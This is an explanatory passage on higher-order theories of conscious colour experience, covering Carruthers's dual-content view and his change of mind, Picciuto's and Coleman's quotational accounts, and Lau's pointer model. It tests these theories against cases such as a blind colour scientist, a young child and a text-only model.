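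The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a similar case in which blind people use a camera connected to a device that turns its picture into a pattern of touches on the back or tongue. At first they feel only a tickling, but after controlling the camera themselves for a while, they begin to perceive objects at a distance, such as an approaching ball. This is good evidence that what people can do with a signal affects what they perceive through it, but the evidence is about perceiving space. No comparable evidence shows that a person who learns more about red comes to perceive it.

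### Who would experience red on Carruthers's theory?

On this theory, understanding how things seem can transform a perception of red, but it can't create one. Someone therefore needs both.

| Case | Perception of red in the store | Understanding of how things seem | Conscious experience of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted adult looking at a tomato | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sighted two-year-old looking at a tomato | Yes | Perhaps not yet | Only if she has this understanding |
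| Color scientist blind from birth | No | Yes | No |
| Text-only model | No | Unknown | No |

The blind scientist understands how things seem, and her own experiences of sound and touch are conscious in the ordinary way. But no perception of red is available to her mind-reading system. On Carruthers's theory, unlike Rosenthal's, she therefore has no experience of red even if an electrode makes her think she is seeing it.

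The blind man whose sensor buzzes one way for red and another for green is a harder case. Carruthers discusses a similar one, in which a device in a man's eyes makes hotter things look whiter. The man learns this and starts to infer that white things are hot. Carruthers says that what he sees still has the content *white*, because he recognizes white first and infers heat afterwards. By the same reasoning, the blind man's sensation is of a buzz as long as he has to infer the color from it. If he stopped thinking about the buzz and went straight to "That's red", the sensation might come to represent red, and it might then also have the content *seems red*. Yet few people would expect it to feel like seeing a tomato. Carruthers could say that a visual perception represents many fine shades and the buzz doesn't, but that would add a requirement, and a better device might meet it.

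Suppose a text-only model had a system that understood how things seem and could apply that understanding to the model's internal states for color words. At most, those states would come to represent that the word "red" seems to be present. The model might reason perfectly about how tomatoes look to people, but this reasoning would not give it an experience of red, just as it does not give the scientist one.

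The theory implies that if a two-year-old doesn't understand how things seem, she has no conscious experience of the red cup she asks for. In the same chapter, Carruthers says we have little reason to think that any creatures except human beings have conscious experiences of this kind. Most people will find the theory too restrictive, especially if they are sure that dogs feel pain.

### Carruthers's change of mind

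According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Carruthers had given up every form of higher-order theory by 2017, including this one. He now defends a first-order theory, on which a conscious perception of red doesn't require any representation of that perception. On such theories, it is enough that a detailed perception of red is available for forming beliefs about red things and deciding what to do about them.

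Carruthers once thought that first-order theories couldn't explain the difference between conscious and unconscious perception, such as blindsight. He has since answered his own arguments and concluded that nothing higher-order is needed to explain it. A first-order theorist can say, for instance, that an unconscious perception guides movements but isn't available for forming beliefs. Carruthers still thinks his old theory is better than theories like Rosenthal's, which require an actual thought.

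This doesn't affect his arguments about content. His examples of the child, the retina and the lenses are meant to show that content depends on use, and none of them requires consciousness to involve higher-order states. But there is now one less reason to accept consumer semantics, which had gained support from the dual-content theory when that theory required it and seemed the best explanation of conscious experience. If a perception can be conscious without the content *seems red*, a theorist of consciousness doesn't have to explain how it could get that content.

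On a first-order theory, the blind scientist and the text-only model still have no experience of red, because neither perceives red. The two-year-old does experience red on this theory, whether or not she has a concept of seeing.

### Quoting the sensation

Other philosophers kept the higher-order approach but changed how the higher-order state refers to the sensation. Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, begins with cases where the two don't match. If someone's higher-order state represents her perception of a circle as a perception of a square, a theorist like Rosenthal has to say that the perception is conscious but that having it is like seeing a square, which Picciuto finds incoherent.

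Making the two states parts of one larger state doesn't solve the problem. Uriah Kriegel holds that a conscious state represents itself, but as Picciuto points out, such a state could still combine a perception of green with the judgment "I am experiencing yellow".

Picciuto's solution is that the higher-order part quotes the perception. The phrase *the word "dog"* can't refer to the word "cat", because it contains the word it is about. In the same way, a conscious state could consist of a concept of experience with a perception inside it, as if in quotation marks. If the perception is of red, the whole state is about an experience of red. David Papineau and Katalin Balog had already used this idea to explain phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think about conscious experiences. Picciuto uses it to explain what makes an experience conscious.

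Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, reaches a similar view from another complaint about Rosenthal. He imagines a woman looking down at a stiff sheet of blue velvet while someone pushes a rabbit-shaped figure up into it from below. She sees the shape of a rabbit in the cloth but not the figure itself. If someone takes the figure away and the velvet keeps its shape, what she sees doesn't change. Coleman thinks that Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts hide our sensations as the velvet hides the figure. On Rosenthal's theory, a thought about a sensation can produce the same experience when the sensation is gone, so Coleman concludes that we were never conscious of the sensation itself. He doesn't claim that this refutes Rosenthal, who wanted to explain how our mental lives appear to us, but it does mean that the theory leaves out something many people hoped for.

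For Coleman, the higher-order state is only a frame, something like "This state is present: ___", and the sensation fills the gap. He compares it to the words "under construction" painted on a bridge, where the bridge itself serves as the subject of the sentence. The frame adds no color, so it can't turn a sensation of red into an experience of green. He argues that even if the frame meant "The opposite of this state is here", a person would still experience red when a sensation of red filled the gap, just as a sign reading "The opposite of this is here" beside a chasm wouldn't make anyone see a mountain.

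On Coleman's view, an empty frame produces no experience, because it presents nothing to be aware of. His view therefore excludes the targetless thoughts that Rosenthal allows. People can still make mistakes when they think about their experiences. A dental patient who expects pain may feel the cold of a needle, take it for pain and flinch. Coleman would say that the patient experiences cold and has a false thought about it.

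Neither Picciuto's theory nor Coleman's requires a concept of red. Picciuto's requires a concept of experience, while Coleman thinks that something as simple as a pointing device, with no concepts, might be enough. That would make it easier to believe that babies and animals have conscious experiences.

Coleman's view also changes what a higher-order theorist needs from a theory of content. The frame is about the sensation because it contains the sensation, not because of any inference or lawful connection. The theorist must still explain what makes the sensation a sensation of *red*, but Rosenthal's account of mental qualities could do that without mentioning concepts. The two blind women whose neighbors use "red" for different colors would then not have different experiences after identical strokes, because neither would have a sensation to quote. Their thoughts might still be about different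 colors.

### What quotation costs

It isn't clear what quotation in the brain would be. A sensation can be part of a larger brain state without being conscious, so the larger state must also *display* the sensation to other systems. Coleman admits that he has no detailed account of how it does this. He replies that nobody has a complete account of how mental states refer to things either, and few people conclude that they don't refer. The reply is fair, but his theory relies almost entirely on display to explain what makes a sensation conscious, so it matters more that he can't explain display.

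Coleman's theory may also tie experience too closely to sensation. A woman who glances at a crowd may be aware only that some of the shirts were red. If her visual state represented an exact shade for each shirt, and consciousness just displays that state, she should have experienced every shade. Coleman could say that she did but failed to take them in. Rosenthal can give the simpler explanation that her higher-order thought contained only the concept of red. Coleman also has to explain, without appealing to concepts in the higher-order state, how learning about wine can change how it tastes. He thinks concepts in the first-order state could explain this, but he doesn't work out how.

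Coleman and Picciuto disagree about how much of the combined state is conscious. *Consciousness and Mental Quotation*, a thesis that also defends the quotational view, treats the whole complex as the conscious state. Coleman attributes the same claim to Picciuto and objects that if quotation is what makes things conscious, and we are conscious of the quoting part too, then something must quote that part, and so on without end. Coleman avoids this regress by saying that we are conscious only of the quoted sensation.

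### Pointing to the sensation

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has proposed that the higher-order state points to a sensation without repeating its content. In computing, a pointer gives the address of some data without copying them. A pointer to a sensation of red likewise needn't describe red. On Lau's view, the brain has to judge whether activity in its sensory areas reflects the world, comes from imagination or is noise. A person consciously sees red when her brain points to a sensation of red and treats it as a reliable sign of what is in front of her.

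Lau places this process partly in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes work by Lau and Richard Passingham in which people reported seeing less under some conditions, although they could tell the stimuli apart just as well. Their prefrontal activity differed along with their reports. Coleman is tempted to borrow Lau's model, with the prefrontal cortex supplying the frame and the visual cortex supplying the sensation.

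The evidence about the prefrontal cortex is mixed. Damage to it doesn't seem to stop people from experiencing color and shape, whereas damage to the visual cortex can make them blind. People absorbed in a film also show little prefrontal activity. Defenders of a prefrontal theory interpret these findings differently, and a higher-order theorist could place the higher-order states elsewhere in the brain.

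A pointer doesn't describe a sensation, so it can't misdescribe a sensation of red as one of green. But unlike Coleman's frame, it doesn't contain its target, so it could point to the wrong sensation or to nothing. In either case, Lau would have to decide, as Rosenthal did, what the person experiences. He could say that an empty pointer produces no experience of any color, because it has no color content of its own.

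In someone born blind, the pointer might not be empty, because her visual cortex responds to speech. Her brain could point to that activity and even treat it as a reliable sign of something in the world. But if the activity represents spoken words, pointing to it wouldn't make her see red, however much she knew about the color.
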